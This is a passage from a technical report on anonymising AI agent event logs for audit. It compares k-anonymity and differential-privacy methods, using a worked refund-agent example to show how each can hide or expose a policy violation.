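The closest measurement is in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which addresses a different question. It tests how well a language model can infer facts about a user from the tool calls that an agent makes on the user's behalf. The researchers invented 1,000 users with 17 attributes each, including citizenship, religion and name. An agent with real tools then carried out four tasks for each user, in travel, health, shopping and career learning, making 67,950 tool calls in total. The attacking model saw the calls from one task, without the conversation, and had to guess all 17 attributes.

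| What the attacking model saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| nothing about the user | 17.97% |
| tool names, other metadata and order | 14.53% |
| the same, plus tool results | 24.54% |
| the same, plus arguments but no results | 27.71% |
| the complete record of calls | 26.25% |

When the calls were stripped of their arguments and results, the model did worse than when it simply guessed. This supports exporting activity names and their order. The complete calls revealed more, including the right religion in half of the cases, but rarely revealed an identity. Of 16,000 guesses at names, phone numbers, email addresses and government identifiers, 35 were correct.

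These results don't show that order is safe. The attacking model had no prior information about any particular user, whereas a linkage attack depends on such information. A sequence can be unique to one customer even if it reveals nothing about that customer's religion. Duan and colleagues also found that accuracy rose to 32.77% when the model was given all four of a user's tasks together. If the retailer gave each customer a permanent pseudonym, readers could combine that customer's requests in the same way.

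### Rebuilding cases from a process model

A company could withhold the log's rows and give the auditor only a process model with counts. *Control-flow Reconstruction Attacks on Business Process Models* (Kirchmann, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the original log an outsider could recover from such a model.

They used the Inductive Miner to turn each of four real logs into a process tree, a model built from sequences, choices, parallel steps and loops. They then marked every part of the tree with the number of times cases had passed through it. The attacker "plays out" this model by walking through it from the beginning and recording each activity. At a choice, the attacker picks a branch with a probability based on the counts. Loops are harder because the counts give only the average number of repetitions, so they tried several ways of guessing how the repetitions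 were spread over the cases. They generated 100 artificial logs for each method and compared them with the original.

| Log | Activities | Average events per case | Cases rebuilt exactly, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPI Challenge 2013 (closed problems) | 5 | 4.4 | 59% |
| Sepsis | 17 | 14.4 | under 1% |
| BPI Challenge 2017 | 27 | 38.1 | under 1% |
| BPI Challenge 2015 | 399 | 43.5 | under 1% |

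For the 2013 log, an attacker who had the model without counts or probabilities rebuilt only 19% of the cases. Replacing the counts with percentages gave almost no protection if the attacker also knew the total number of cases.

Even the 59% overstates what an attacker would gain, because about four in ten cases in an artificial log are wrong and nothing in the log marks which ones. But an attacker can learn something from a log without rebuilding any case. The artificial logs often reproduced which activities always follow which others, and this may reveal a company's procedures.

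The refund log resembles the 2013 log, and its directly-follows graph reveals nearly everything in it. The only loop is the arrow from L to L. One case must go from L straight to P, and one must go from C to M without a payment. Of the remaining eight, four go from C to P and four go through a human approval. The only thing the attacker doesn't know is where the two extra look-ups belong. Both could be in any one of the ten cases, or they could be in any two. Wherever the attacker puts them, at least seven of the ten sequences will be correct.

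This suggests that different agents need different precautions. If an agent has few tools and a fixed routine, many customers share each sequence, but a diagram with counts may reveal almost as much as the list of sequences. For an agent with dozens of tools and long runs, the diagram hides much more, while a row-level log is likely to contain many unique sequences.

### Fingerprints in network traffic

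Timing can reveal what an agent is doing even to someone who cannot see the activity names. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what an eavesdropper can learn from the encrypted traffic between a user and an online agent. The eavesdropper cannot read the content but can count the packets and measure their size and timing. An agent that generates images, for instance, sends a short text, pauses and then sends a large burst of data.

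The researchers gave each of 50 agents suitable tasks, recorded the traffic and trained a classifier to identify the agent from it. The classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications, was 0.866. They then used the mix of agents each person used over time to guess that person's occupation from 12 broad groups. The correct group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time for simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, and 69.1% of the time for 49 real participants. Three groups picked at random would include the correct one 25% of the time.

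The 69.1% figure doesn't estimate what an auditor could infer from an event log. The eavesdropper can see whose connection it is and wants to know what the agent is doing, while an auditor can read what the agent did but isn't supposed to know for whom. The eavesdropper also has fine-grained timing of one person's use of many agents, while an auditor typically receives one or two timestamps per event from a single company's agent. But the study does show that replacing activity names with codes may not hide the activities if the exporter keeps precise times.

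The names of websites reveal more than traffic volumes do. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examined agents that visit dozens of sites to answer one question. An observer such as an internet provider sees which sites the agent contacts, in what order and when, but not the pages. From these records, a language model reconstructed prompts that scored over 73% for how well they matched the originals in purpose and type of source. From several sessions of the same simulated user, it inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits.

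This seems to conflict with the finding by Duan and colleagues that tool names and order reveal almost nothing. The results probably differ because a site's name reveals much more about the question than a tool name like "search" does. Using the names of visited sites as activities would therefore put much of the content back into the exported log. This exposes companies as well as individuals. Jeong and colleagues mention employees who use agents to research competitors or possible acquisitions, where a list of sites could be enough to show which firm the company wants to buy.

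The pattern of actions can also identify the software vendor. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) reports that a website can identify which of 14 language models controls a visiting browser agent from its actions on the page alone, with F1 scores of up to 96%. Two ways of disguising the traces both failed once the researchers retrained the classifier on disguised examples. A detailed log of a browser agent's actions might therefore reveal whose model a company uses, even if the exporter has deleted the model's name.

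## Hiding a case among similar cases

Sharing a log full of unique sequences is risky, but an auditor needs sequences to test rules. *Differentially Private Release of Event Logs for Process Mining* (2022) notes that counts are enough to draw a directly-follows graph, whereas conformance checking requires an anonymised log. One way to produce such a log is to alter the rare cases until each looks like several others.

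### Three requirements for a group of cases

The basic requirement is k-anonymity, which means that each released case must look the same as at least k − 1 others in everything an attacker might know. In a table of patients, the attacker might know someone's age and postcode and want to learn the diagnosis. The publisher can blur the ages and postcodes and leave the diagnoses unchanged. Event logs don't allow this separation because, as Rafiei, Wagner and van der Aalst point out in *TLKC-Privacy Model for Process Mining*, a few known steps can identify a patient's case, and the other steps are the private information the attacker wants.

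The simplest version for sequences requires every variant to have at least k cases. With k = 3, the refund log fails because cases 8, 9 and 10 are each the only case of their variant.

A group can be large enough and still give away something that all its members share. Cases 5–7 have the same sequence, but all three amounts exceed 5,000 euros. Anyone who knows that a human approved a customer's refund therefore learns that it was a large one. Two stricter requirements deal with this:

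- l-diversity requires each group to contain at least l different values of a sensitive attribute. If the attribute is "above or below 5,000 euros", cases 5–7 have only one value and fail 2-diversity.
- t-closeness requires the distribution of the attribute in each group to differ from its distribution in the whole log by at most t. Amounts above 5,000 euros make up 100% of this group and 40% of the log. The difference is 0.6, so the group passes only if t is at least 0.6.

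The retailer would find both hard to meet, because its rule sends every refund above 5,000 euros to a human. A group with refunds above and below that limit would have to combine approved and unapproved cases under one sequence. The log would no longer show which large refunds a human had approved.

### PRETSA step by step

Fahrenkrog-Petersen, van der Aa and Weidlich developed PRETSA ("prefix-tree-based event log sanitization"). According to the abstract of *PRETSA*, the method protects the employees who carry out a process. Rafiei, Wagner and van der Aalst kept only the k-anonymity part and adapted it to protect the people whose cases the log records. Their version suits the refund customers.

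The method works on prefixes. A prefix is the beginning of a sequence, up to any step. Rösel, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *A Distance Measure for Privacy-preserving Process Mining based on Feature Learning*, describe the procedure, which comes down to three steps:

1. Arrange the sequences in a prefix tree, where cases share a branch for as long as their steps are the same.
2. Find the prefixes that fewer than k cases share.
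3. Merge those cases into the most similar remaining variant. The measure of similarity is edit distance, the smallest number of steps that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other.

All ten refund cases begin with R L. Eight continue with C, case 8 continues with P, and case 9 continues with a second L. After R L C, four cases continue with P, three with A, and case 10 with M. With k = 3, at least three cases must share a prefix, so R L P, R L L and R L C M, which occur once each, are too rare. That leaves two variants to merge those cases into, one beginning R L C P and the other R L C A.

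| Case | Recorded sequence | Edits to reach R L C P M | Edits to reach R L C A P M | Released sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | R L P M | 1 | 2 | R L C P M |
| 9 | R L L L C A P M | 3 | 2 | R L C A P M |
| 10 | R L C M | 1 | 2 | R L C P M |

The released log has six cases of R L C P M and four of R L C A P M. If the exporter also removes the amounts and exact times, an attacker who knows a customer's sequence has at most a one-in-four chance of picking the right case.

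But the auditor now sees ten payments, each preceded by a policy check, whereas the original log had nine payments, eight of them checked. Case 8 has gained a check that the original log did not record, which hides the only violation, and case 10 has changed from a refusal to a payment.

### Why the violations disappear first

Rare cases are the riskiest to release and often the ones an auditor is looking for. With PRETSA, an agent can break a rule in the same way k − 1 times without the auditor seeing it. In a log of 1,000 refunds with k = 20, that is 19 refunds, or 1.9% of all cases. Even more violations can go unseen if they take several forms. For example, 60 skipped checks spread evenly over four variants would give each variant only 15 cases, which is below k.

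If at least k cases break the rule in the same way, their variant stays in the log. PRETSA never adds a variant that was not in the original log, but it can move compliant cases into a variant that breaks the rule. Suppose the unchecked payment R L P M were common, and the agent once refused a request without checking the policy (R L M). That refusal is one edit from R L P M and two from R L C P M, so PRETSA would turn it into an unchecked payment.

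A better measure of similarity helps only to a degree. Rösel and colleagues criticise edit distance for treating all activities as equally different. In a loan process, replacing "calculate rate" with "report fraud" counts as one edit, the same as replacing it with "negotiate rate", so a fraud case can end up among ordinary loans. Their alternative learns from the log which activities occur in similar contexts. It preserved more of the order of steps in the log of sepsis patients, did better in some respects on a log of environmental permits and made no noticeable difference on a log of travel expenses. It could not have stopped case 8 from being hidden, because both remaining variants contain a policy check.

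A more thorough search for merges has the same limit. Fahrenkrog-Petersen reports in *Anonymization Techniques for Privacy-preserving Process Mining* that a later version of PRETSA preserves more of the log than the original. Another version finds the best set of merges but almost never finishes on real logs. On the refund log, even the best set would turn case 8 into a compliant case.

The program that Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues published returns a list of the cases it modified. For the refund log, the list would contain cases 8, 9 and 10, and someone inside the company could compare them with the rule. An auditor who received only the length of the list would still know that three of the ten sequences differ from what was recorded.

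### TLKC and the attacker's assumed knowledge

Plain k-anonymity assumes that an attacker might know everything in a sequence, and this makes varied logs expensive to protect. Rafiei and van der Aalst (2021), in *Group-Based Privacy Preservation Techniques for Process Mining*, give an example with eight hospital cases and 30 events, where a simple method had to remove 12 events to reach k = 2. Real attackers rarely know so much. TLKC, which Rafiei, Wagner and van der Aalst adapted from a method for location data, sets a limit on their knowledge and removed only six events from the same example. Each of its letters is a setting:

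- T is the precision of the times: seconds, minutes, hours or days. The method counts times from the start of each case, so real dates do not appear.
- L is the largest number of events that the attacker knows about a case.
- K is the smallest number of cases that must match any such knowledge.
- C is the highest confidence with which the attacker may infer a sensitive value. With C = 0.5, no diagnosis may apply to more than half of the matching cases.

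The user also chooses what kind of knowledge to assume: which activities occurred, how often, in what order, or in what order and how far apart in time.

TLKC then finds the smallest pieces of knowledge that match too few cases or reveal too much. Each event's score is the number of these pieces that deleting the event would remove, divided by one plus the number of frequent patterns that the deletion would destroy. TLKC deletes the highest-scoring event everywhere it occurs in the log, and repeats this until none of these pieces remain.

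This example applies TLKC to the refund log with K = 3 and an attacker who knows the order of up to two steps, leaving C aside for now. The only knowledge that matches fewer than three cases is that one look-up came at some point after another, which happens only in case 9. TLKC therefore deletes the look-up step (L) from all ten cases. Case 8 becomes R P M, and the auditor can still see that the agent paid without a check.

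Case 8 stays in the log because TLKC is based only on steps that the attacker knows did happen, and any two steps of case 8 also occur, in the same order, in at least eight other cases. The auditor and anyone else who receives the log can therefore see the violation in case 8. The method offers no protection against someone who knows that a step did not happen, such as a colleague who has heard about the refusal in case 10.

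The setting C can also remove evidence. Suppose the retailer treats amounts above 5,000 euros as sensitive and sets C at 0.8. Anyone who knows that a human approved a refund can be certain it was a large one, so TLKC deletes every A from the log. The auditor can then no longer test whether large refunds went to a human.

### The measured cost

Rafiei and colleagues tested TLKC on the sepsis log, which has 846 variants in 1,050 cases. Their strong setting was T = minutes, L = 8, K = 80 and C = 0.2. Deleting rare variants would have left nothing at K = 80, because the most common variant has only 35 cases. Rafiei and van der Aalst later tested an improved version with L = 6 and K = 60, and added a log of loan applications. The last two columns below show the total count on the surviving arrows of the directly-follows graph, divided by the total in the original graph.

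| What the attacker knows | Sepsis: activities left, of 16 | Sepsis: graph counts left | Loans: graph counts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| which activities occurred | 8 | 83% | 100% |
| how often each occurred | 8 | 65% | 100% |
| their order | 4 | 38% | 100% |
| their order and the time between them | 2 | 2% | 42% |

*Privacy-Preserving Directly-Follows Graphs* (Elkoumy, Pankova and Dumas, 2020) reports that TLKC under a strong setting left only 13% of the activities in the sepsis log, a figure that critics of the method quote. The bottom row explains this figure, since two of the 16 activities remained against the best-informed attacker. Half remained against an attacker who knows only which activities occurred.

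The loan log did much better because its 13,087 cases follow only 17 variants, an average of 770 cases each. The number of cases per variant therefore seems to matter at least as much as the method.

Losing whole activities is a particular problem for rule checks, because a compliant payment looks like a violation when its policy check is missing from the log. Elkoumy, Pankova and Dumas require their method to keep every activity, because removing one changes what the arrows in a directly-follows graph mean.

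The usual quality scores can hide such losses. In tests by Rafiei and colleagues, some of the simple methods scored higher than TLKC on how well a discovered model fitted the log. This was because they removed most of the variants, and a log with little variety is easy to model.

### Singling out and repeated releases

K-anonymity also allows some attacks that don't depend on a known sequence. One is singling out, which means finding a description that fits exactly one person in the data. European data-protection law names it as a way of identifying someone. Elkoumy, Pankova and Dumas cite a proof by Cohen and Nissim that, in some settings, an attacker can single someone out of k-anonymised data with a probability of 37%.

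A figure of this size can arise in the grouped refund log, where four customers share the sequence R L C A P M. The attacker adds an unrelated condition that each of them has a one-in-four chance of meeting, such as a birthday between January and March. The chance that exactly one of the four meets it is (3/4)³, or 42%. For a group of k customers and a one-in-k condition, the chance approaches 37% as k grows. This is a weaker result than naming a customer, because the attacker doesn't learn who the person is, but it means that an attacker can still single someone out in a group of k.

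Repeated releases do more practical damage. Suppose the retailer sends the auditor a growing log every month, and the log contains four human-approved refunds in June and five in July. Both versions meet the requirement for k = 3. But someone who knows that a customer's July refund went to a human can compare the two versions, rule out the four older cases and read the fifth.

*Privacy-Preserving Continuous Event Data Publishing* measured this effect on the sepsis log with two releases, the second of which contained one new case. In the second release alone, at least 90 cases matched anything an attacker might know about the order of up to five steps. An attacker who compared the two releases, and assumed that the anonymisation had removed at most one event per case, could reduce this minimum to nine. For attackers who allowed for more removed events, at least one case became unique. The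 attack weakened as the number of new cases grew.

The retailer could avoid this comparison by sending only new cases each month. Each group would then have to come from a single month's cases, so more cases would be too rare to release unaltered. Elkoumy, Pankova and Dumas add that the risks of separate k-anonymous releases do not combine into a known total, whereas the noise-based guarantees of differential privacy do.

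### Audits that a grouped log can serve

Grouping keeps common behaviour, so an auditor can use a grouped log to study an agent's typical conduct. In the refund log, four of ten cases went to a human both before and after grouping. An auditor could check which routes most refunds take, or whether the mix of routes changed after a software update. An auditor may also be able to study delays. In the sepsis log, Rafiei and colleagues found the same bottlenecks before and after anonymisation, except when the log was anonymised against the attacker who knew the time between steps.

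The retailer can also run its rule checks before grouping and report that one of nine payments had no policy check. It should give this total alongside the grouped log, because marking case 8 as a violation would make it recognisable again. The auditor then has to rely on whoever ran the rule checks.

That combination is probably enough for a routine review of a refund agent with few tools and thousands of short runs. It isn't enough for investigating an incident or a single customer's complaint, because the auditor needs to know what happened in one case. It also doesn't suit a search for violations that nobody has written a rule for yet, because the grouping would hide them before anyone looked.

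Groups of runs with identical sequences shrink quickly as runs get longer. Suppose an agent takes the usual next step 95% of the time and otherwise takes one fixed alternative, independently at each step. Among 1,000 runs of five steps, about 98% would share their sequence with at least 19 others. With 40 steps, only about 13% would, all of them runs that took the usual step every time, and a method with k = 20 would have to alter or remove most of the rest. Real agents repeat themselves more than this on some tasks and less on others. But the collections of agent runs with dozens of tools and about 40 calls per task are likely to resemble the sepsis log, which averages 1.2 cases per variant, more than the loan log.

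An exporter can reduce the variety beforehand, for instance by recording repeated look-ups as one. Case 9 would then join cases 5–7 without any invented or missing type of step. *The Impact of Event Data Partitioning on Privacy-aware Process Discovery* (2025) finds that dividing the events into parts before anonymising them can preserve more of the process. Dividing an agent's run of 40 steps into shorter parts should produce larger groups of similar parts. The exporter would have to keep each policy check in the same part as its payment, or the auditor could no longer test whether the check came first.

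## Adding noise with differential privacy

Unlike grouping, differential privacy gives protection that doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. The exporter adds random noise to its results, so that each result would be almost as likely if any one case were missing from the log.

### The definition and the Laplace mechanism

Take two logs that differ by a single case, such as the refund log with and without case 8. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of logs L₁ and L₂ and every set S of possible results,

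Pr[M(L₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(L₂) ∈ S]

Either log can take the role of L₁, so the bound works in both directions. A smaller ε (epsilon) keeps the two probabilities closer together and so gives stronger protection. The bound holds even against an attacker who knows every other case in the log.

The usual method for counts is the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise whose probability density is highest at zero and falls exponentially with distance from zero. The scale of this noise is the largest change that one case can make to the result, divided by ε. One case changes the number of cases that follow R L P M by at most 1, so the scale is 1/ε. If the true count is c, a released value x has probability density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x − c|). Removing a case moves c by at most 1, which changes this density by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

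| ε | Largest factor (e^ε) | Noise scale | 95% of the noise lies within | Chance that a count of 1 rounds to zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 100 | ±300 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10 | ±30 | 48% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1 | ±3 | 30% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.5 | ±1.5 | 18% |

In *Privacy-Preserving Process Mining*, Mannhardt, Koschmider and colleagues (2019) regard the choice of ε as essentially a social question. People may tolerate a doubling or tripling of the probability of harm if the harm is very unlikely to begin with, but an increase of only 1% if the risk is already close to unacceptable.

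### One violation and fifty violations

At ε = 1, the noise hides case 8. The true count of R L P M is 1, and noise of scale 1 falls below −0.5 with probability ½ × e^(−0.5), so about 30% of releases round to zero or less. If the agent had never skipped a check, the true count would be 0, and about 30% of releases would still round to one or more.

A better statistical test would help little. A released value x is e^(|x| − |x − 1|) times as likely with one violation as with none. This ratio reaches its maximum of e, about 2.72, for every x of 1 or more, so a released count of 6 is no stronger evidence of a violation than a count of 1. An auditor who initially considered the two cases equally likely could become at most 73% sure that the violation happened.

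The same limit applies to other kinds of noise. The two logs differ by one case, so the definition of differential privacy caps the ratio for every possible result, and therefore for every test an auditor could run on that result. If the retailer releases noisy counts of all variants, and the alternative is that case 8 did include a check, the ratio can reach e², or about 7.4, because two counts then differ by 1.

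If the agent skipped the check in 50 of 10,000 cases, the same noise would put 95% of releases between 47 and 53, and only about one in 44,000 below 40. If the agent skips each check with a probability of 0.5%, chance alone makes the number of violations vary with a standard deviation of 7. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, so it adds very little uncertainty to an estimate of the agent's error rate.

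This works best if the exporter counts the violations directly. If the 50 violations were spread over 25 variants with two cases each, the noise would obscure most of the individual counts. If an auditor added up the 25 noisy counts, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of about 7, compared with 1.4 for a direct count.

### Noisy counts of arrows and variants

Mannhardt and colleagues designed a "privacy engine", a program inside the company that answers analysts' queries with noisy counts. It supports two queries: how often one activity directly follows another, and how many cases follow a given sequence.

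For the first query, the engine has to return a count for every possible arrow, because leaving out the unused ones would reveal which steps never occurred. The refund agent's six activities, plus the start and end of a case, allow 49 arrows, and 11 of these occur in the log. With noise of scale 1, the counts for about 30% of the 38 unused arrows would round to one or more, so the auditor would see roughly as many false arrows as real ones.

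A case also adds to the counts on several arrows. Case 9 (R L L L C A P M) adds nine in total, including the arrows from the start and to the end. Mannhardt and colleagues note that a guarantee of e^ε for one row weakens to e^(gε) for someone with g rows in the data. Protecting the whole of case 9 at ε = 1 therefore takes noise of scale 9. An agent run of 40 steps would need noise of scale 41, and 95% of that noise would lie within ±123.

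Variant counts avoid this problem because each case follows only one variant. But the number of possible sequences is unlimited, so the engine can't return a count for each. It also can't return counts only for the sequences that occur, because a sequence's presence in the results would reveal that somebody followed it.

### Invented sequences

*SaCoFa* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Kabierski and colleagues, 2021) describes the solution, which was to build the sequences step by step. The program counts the cases that begin with each possible first activity and adds noise to each count. It drops beginnings whose noisy count is below a threshold, extends each of the others by every possible next activity, and repeats the process up to a maximum length.

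If the exporter counted all 7,776 possible sequences of five steps, added noise of scale 1 to each count and applied no threshold, about 2,400 sequences that nobody followed would appear with a count of at least one. A threshold of 10 would remove almost all of these, but also most real variants with fewer than ten cases.

In a hospital example from the *SaCoFa* paper, the released log contains a patient who leaves the hospital before registering. SaCoFa reduces such errors by learning rules from the original log, such as "release never comes before registration", and making sequences that break them less likely to appear. In tests on three logs, at ε = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, process models built from SaCoFa's output matched the original logs considerably better than those built from the older method's output, except for traffic fines at ε = 0.01, where the two methods were about equal.

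They also argue that obviously impossible sequences weaken the protection, because an attacker can discard them. This is doubtful for the formal guarantee, because *Differentially Private Inductive Miner* cites a theorem that further processing of a differentially private result cannot increase the leakage. An auditor can also discard impossible sequences, but not R L P M, because an agent can pay without checking.

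Because SaCoFa learns its rules from the log, a single case can change which sequences the noise tends to produce. Case 8 is the only one in the refund log with a payment that doesn't follow a policy check. Without it, SaCoFa would learn that every payment follows a check and make unchecked payments less likely to appear. Wangelik, Rafiei and colleagues (2025), in *Releasing Differentially Private Event Logs Using Generative Models*, point out that the *SaCoFa* paper doesn't measure the privacy loss from learning the rules.

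### Adding times and attributes

Counts of sequences contain no amounts or times. Fahrenkrog-Petersen, van der Aa and Weidlich (2020), in *PRIPEL*, add them in three steps. PRIPEL first produces noisy variant counts with the prefix method. It then matches the released sequences to similar real cases and copies those cases' times and attributes. Finally, it adds noise to each copied value. These are some of the results for the sepsis log:

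| | Original | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,050 | 13,152 | 7,002 | 5,175 |
| Infection suspected | 81% | 75% | 67% | 51% |
| Median duration of a case (days) | 5.3 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 9.6 |

Each real case can be matched only once, so at ε = 1 at least 85% of the released cases had no match. PRIPEL gives unmatched cases randomly drawn attributes. In a refund log, the amounts would then no longer correspond to the human approvals, so an auditor could not test whether large refunds were sent to a human for review.

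The shift from 81% towards 50% comes from the noise added to yes-or-no values. A standard method keeps the true answer with a probability of e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, and otherwise flips it. This alone would turn 81% into about 64%. An auditor who knows ε can work backwards to estimate the original percentage, but can't recover the answer for any one patient.

Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues warn that PRIPEL may give wrong results about individual cases, and they suggest using PRETSA when false positives matter. But PRETSA turned case 8 into a compliant case, so it can hide real violations.

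### Releasing a log without invented violations

*Differentially Private Release of Event Logs for Process Mining* proposes a method that randomly duplicates or deletes whole cases and adds noise to the times, while keeping the order of events within each case. The method never adds a variant absent from the original log, partly because every invented variant could be a false positive in conformance checking.

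The publisher sets a "guessing advantage", the largest acceptable increase in an attacker's chance of guessing something about a person correctly, and the method calculates ε from this. For an advantage of 0.3, the method assumes the worst case, an attacker whose chance rises from 35% to 65%, which gives ε = 1.24 for the sequences. The paper calculates separate ε values for the times.

The researchers tested the method on 14 logs. They measured the distortion as the amount of the count that would have to move between arrows to turn the anonymised directly-follows graph back into the original, so lower scores are better. On the sepsis log, with a guessing advantage of 0.2 and an average ε of 1.31, their method scored 57, or 32 if it first removed the riskiest cases. PRIPEL scored 118 and SaCoFa scored 121.

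The methods behind these scores may not give equally strong protection. *Differentially Private Inductive Miner* argues that this method, PRIPEL and a later version of SaCoFa all fail to meet the definition of differential privacy. If a method never invents variants, a rare variant in its output proves that somebody followed it.

The same argument shows that a strictly differentially private method that never invents a violation can never show an auditor a real one. Suppose a method releases the sequence R L P M only if the log contains it. Without case 8, the refund log doesn't contain this sequence, so the probability of releasing it is 0. With case 8, the definition allows a probability of at most e^ε × 0, which is also 0.

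A company can't tell from the output whether its software meets the definition of differential privacy. The US standards agency NIST gives guidance on this question in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

### Process models and artificial logs

An exporter can release a process model instead of a log. *Differentially Private Inductive Miner* first counts how many cases contain each arrow. It selects the arrows with the highest noisy counts, builds a model from them and calculates a noisy score for how well the model fits the log. If the score is below 0.95, it may try again, up to a set limit.

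The researchers tested this on 14 logs at ε = 3.75, 1.25 and 0.125. Most models had a fitness of about 0.95, and only one log's model fell below 0.9. Fitness mostly reflects common behaviour, so this is a good result for someone who wants to know how a process usually works. But in the refund log, an arrow with a count of 1, such as the one from L to P, could easily be replaced by an arrow that never occurred. In the paper's own example, the method selects an arrow from surgery to surgery with a noisy count of 7.64, although no patient in the log had two operations in a row.

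Another approach is to train a neural network on the variants, adding noise during training, and then use it to generate an artificial log. Wangelik and colleagues tested two such networks on three logs, with ε between 0.001 and 2. Their guarantee is slightly weaker because it adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the definition. On a log from an incident-management system, the networks still produced usable output when δ was below 0.001, but the two older methods in the comparison did not. With weaker guarantees, the older methods were better on a log of loan applications with only 17 variants.

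These networks generate only variants that exist in the original log. The extra δ allows such a method to reveal a lone violation with a probability of at most δ. The usual recommendation is to keep δ below one divided by the number of people in the data, which is less than one in a thousand for the sepsis log. Wangelik and colleagues acknowledge that if a rare variant appears, someone who knows whose case it was can identify that person.

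Dividing the process into parts before adding noise can reduce the number of invented arrows, because noise then can't link activities in different parts. *The Impact of Event Data Partitioning on Privacy-aware Process Discovery* tested this on three logs at ε = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Precision measures how little a model allows beyond what the log contains. Partitioning raised it from below 0.2 to as much as 0.6 when noise was added to arrow counts, but made little difference with SaCoFa.

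The gain may partly come from weaker protection. The paper relies on a rule that separate datasets can each use the full ε without raising the total privacy loss. But one case can contribute events to several parts, so its losses should add up. With three parts at ε = 1 each, the guarantee for that case would be closer to ε = 3.

### Choosing what to protect

All these guarantees apply to a chosen unit, which so far has been one case. Real deployments often use units that don't correspond to individuals, and O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit* warns that this obscures what the guarantee means. A retailer that promises ε = 1 per refund request gives a much weaker guarantee to a customer who makes many requests.

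| Protected unit | Example | Noise scale for a count at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| case | one refund request | 1 |
| customer | someone with 20 requests | 20 |
| employee | a supervisor who approved 2,000 refunds | 2,000 |
| client firm | a retailer that supplies 4,000 of a software vendor's 10,000 cases | 4,000 |

If the exporter used noise of scale 1 for the customer with 20 requests, the limit on what an observer could infer would be a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, which gives no protection in practice. *SaCoFa* and *Differentially Private Release of Event Logs for Process Mining* both recommend dividing ε by the largest number of cases one person can have.

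One very frequent customer would then increase the noise for everyone. The retailer can avoid this by including at most, say, two randomly chosen requests per customer in each release. The noise scale falls to 2, but the auditor no longer sees every violation, and customers who make many requests have less weight in the error rate.

Noise large enough to protect employees or client firms would obscure a count of 50 violations. If it hides whether a firm supplied 40% of the cases, it is too large to allow an error rate of 0.5% to be measured. Even in a log from a single retailer, noise that protects individual cases or customers doesn't hide facts about the whole business, such as the share of refunds that go to a human.

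### Repeated audits

Privacy loss adds up across releases. If an auditor asks for the same count every month for a year, with fresh noise at ε = 1 each time, the total is ε = 12. By averaging the 12 answers, the auditor can reduce the chance of mistaking one violation for none from 30% to about 11%. To keep the total at 1, the retailer would have to use ε = 1/12 each time, which means noise of scale 12. A true count of 50 would then appear as a number between 14 and 86 in 95% of releases.

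As with grouped logs, sending only new cases each month avoids much of this loss. The guarantee for each case stays at ε = 1 however long the audit lasts. But a customer who asks for a refund every month appears in all 12 releases, so the guarantee for that customer still weakens to ε = 12.

*DPolicy* (2025) points out that because privacy losses add up, differential privacy can track the combined effect of many releases, which makes it useful for managing an organisation's overall risk. The privacy engine of Mannhardt and colleagues does this with a budget that each query partly uses up. Once the budget runs out, the engine refuses further access to that part of the log. This could be awkward in an audit, where one answer often leads to another question. An auditor who uses up the whole budget on routine counts can't ask which software version caused a sudden rise in violations. It would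 be sensible to reserve part of the budget for such questions.

Once the retailer has released a noisy result, the auditor can analyse it in any number of ways without further loss of privacy. A single table of violations by month and software version may therefore give the auditor more information for the same loss of privacy than a series of separate queries.

The auditor also has to trust whoever adds the noise. Suppose there was one real violation and ε = 1. A retailer that secretly drew the noise three times would have a 66% chance of getting at least one result that rounds to zero, and it could release only that result. The auditor could not detect this from the released number.

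### Audit questions that suit noisy counts

Noisy counts suit questions about rates and trends in large logs. An auditor can use them to estimate how often an agent pays without a check, and to see whether that rate rose after an update or whether one version asks for human approval more often than another. If violations rose from 50 to 100 per 10,000 cases, noise of scale 1 would barely affect the conclusion.

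Noisy counts can also put an upper bound on the number of rare violations. If the true count were five or more, a release at ε = 1 would round to zero or less in under 1% of cases. An auditor who receives a zero can therefore be fairly confident that there were fewer than five violations. That may be enough for a routine check of thousands of small refunds, but not for a rule where a single breach matters, such as a ban on sending payment details to outsiders.

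Differential privacy is the wrong method for investigating one incident or proving that a particular event happened, because a per-case guarantee hides this information.

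## Prompts, tool outputs and other free text

Grouping and noise both depend on values that recur across cases. *Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing in Process Mining* (2021), which defines the usual anonymisation operations for event logs, lists an event's four main attributes as case, activity, time and resource (whoever carried out the step). *Differentially Private Release of Event Logs for Process Mining* assumes only the first three and leaves other columns to future work. An agent trace also contains whole paragraphs of text.

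Suppose the customer in case 9, who received 9,000 euros, had sent the refund agent this message: "Three pallets of shelving are nine days late, and we open our shop in Trieste on Saturday."

No other customer will write the same message. The refund agent's six activities allow 7,776 five-step sequences, but a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10⁵¹ 17-word messages. With k = 3, the exporter would have to change or delete nearly every message in the log, because there would be no common message to merge the rare ones into. Adding noise to the counts doesn't help either, because almost every message occurs only once.

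The identifying details also have no separate column that the exporter could blur. In the customer's message, the city, the opening day, the shelving and the three late pallets would each fit many shops, but together they probably fit only one. A reader of the local newspaper might recognise it, and the haulier certainly would.

### Where text enters a trace

The customer's message is only one of the texts in the trace of case 9. If the retailer used a second agent for payments, the trace might contain all of these:

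| Place in the trace | Possible text in case 9 |
|---|---|
| system prompt | the retailer's standing instructions to the agent |
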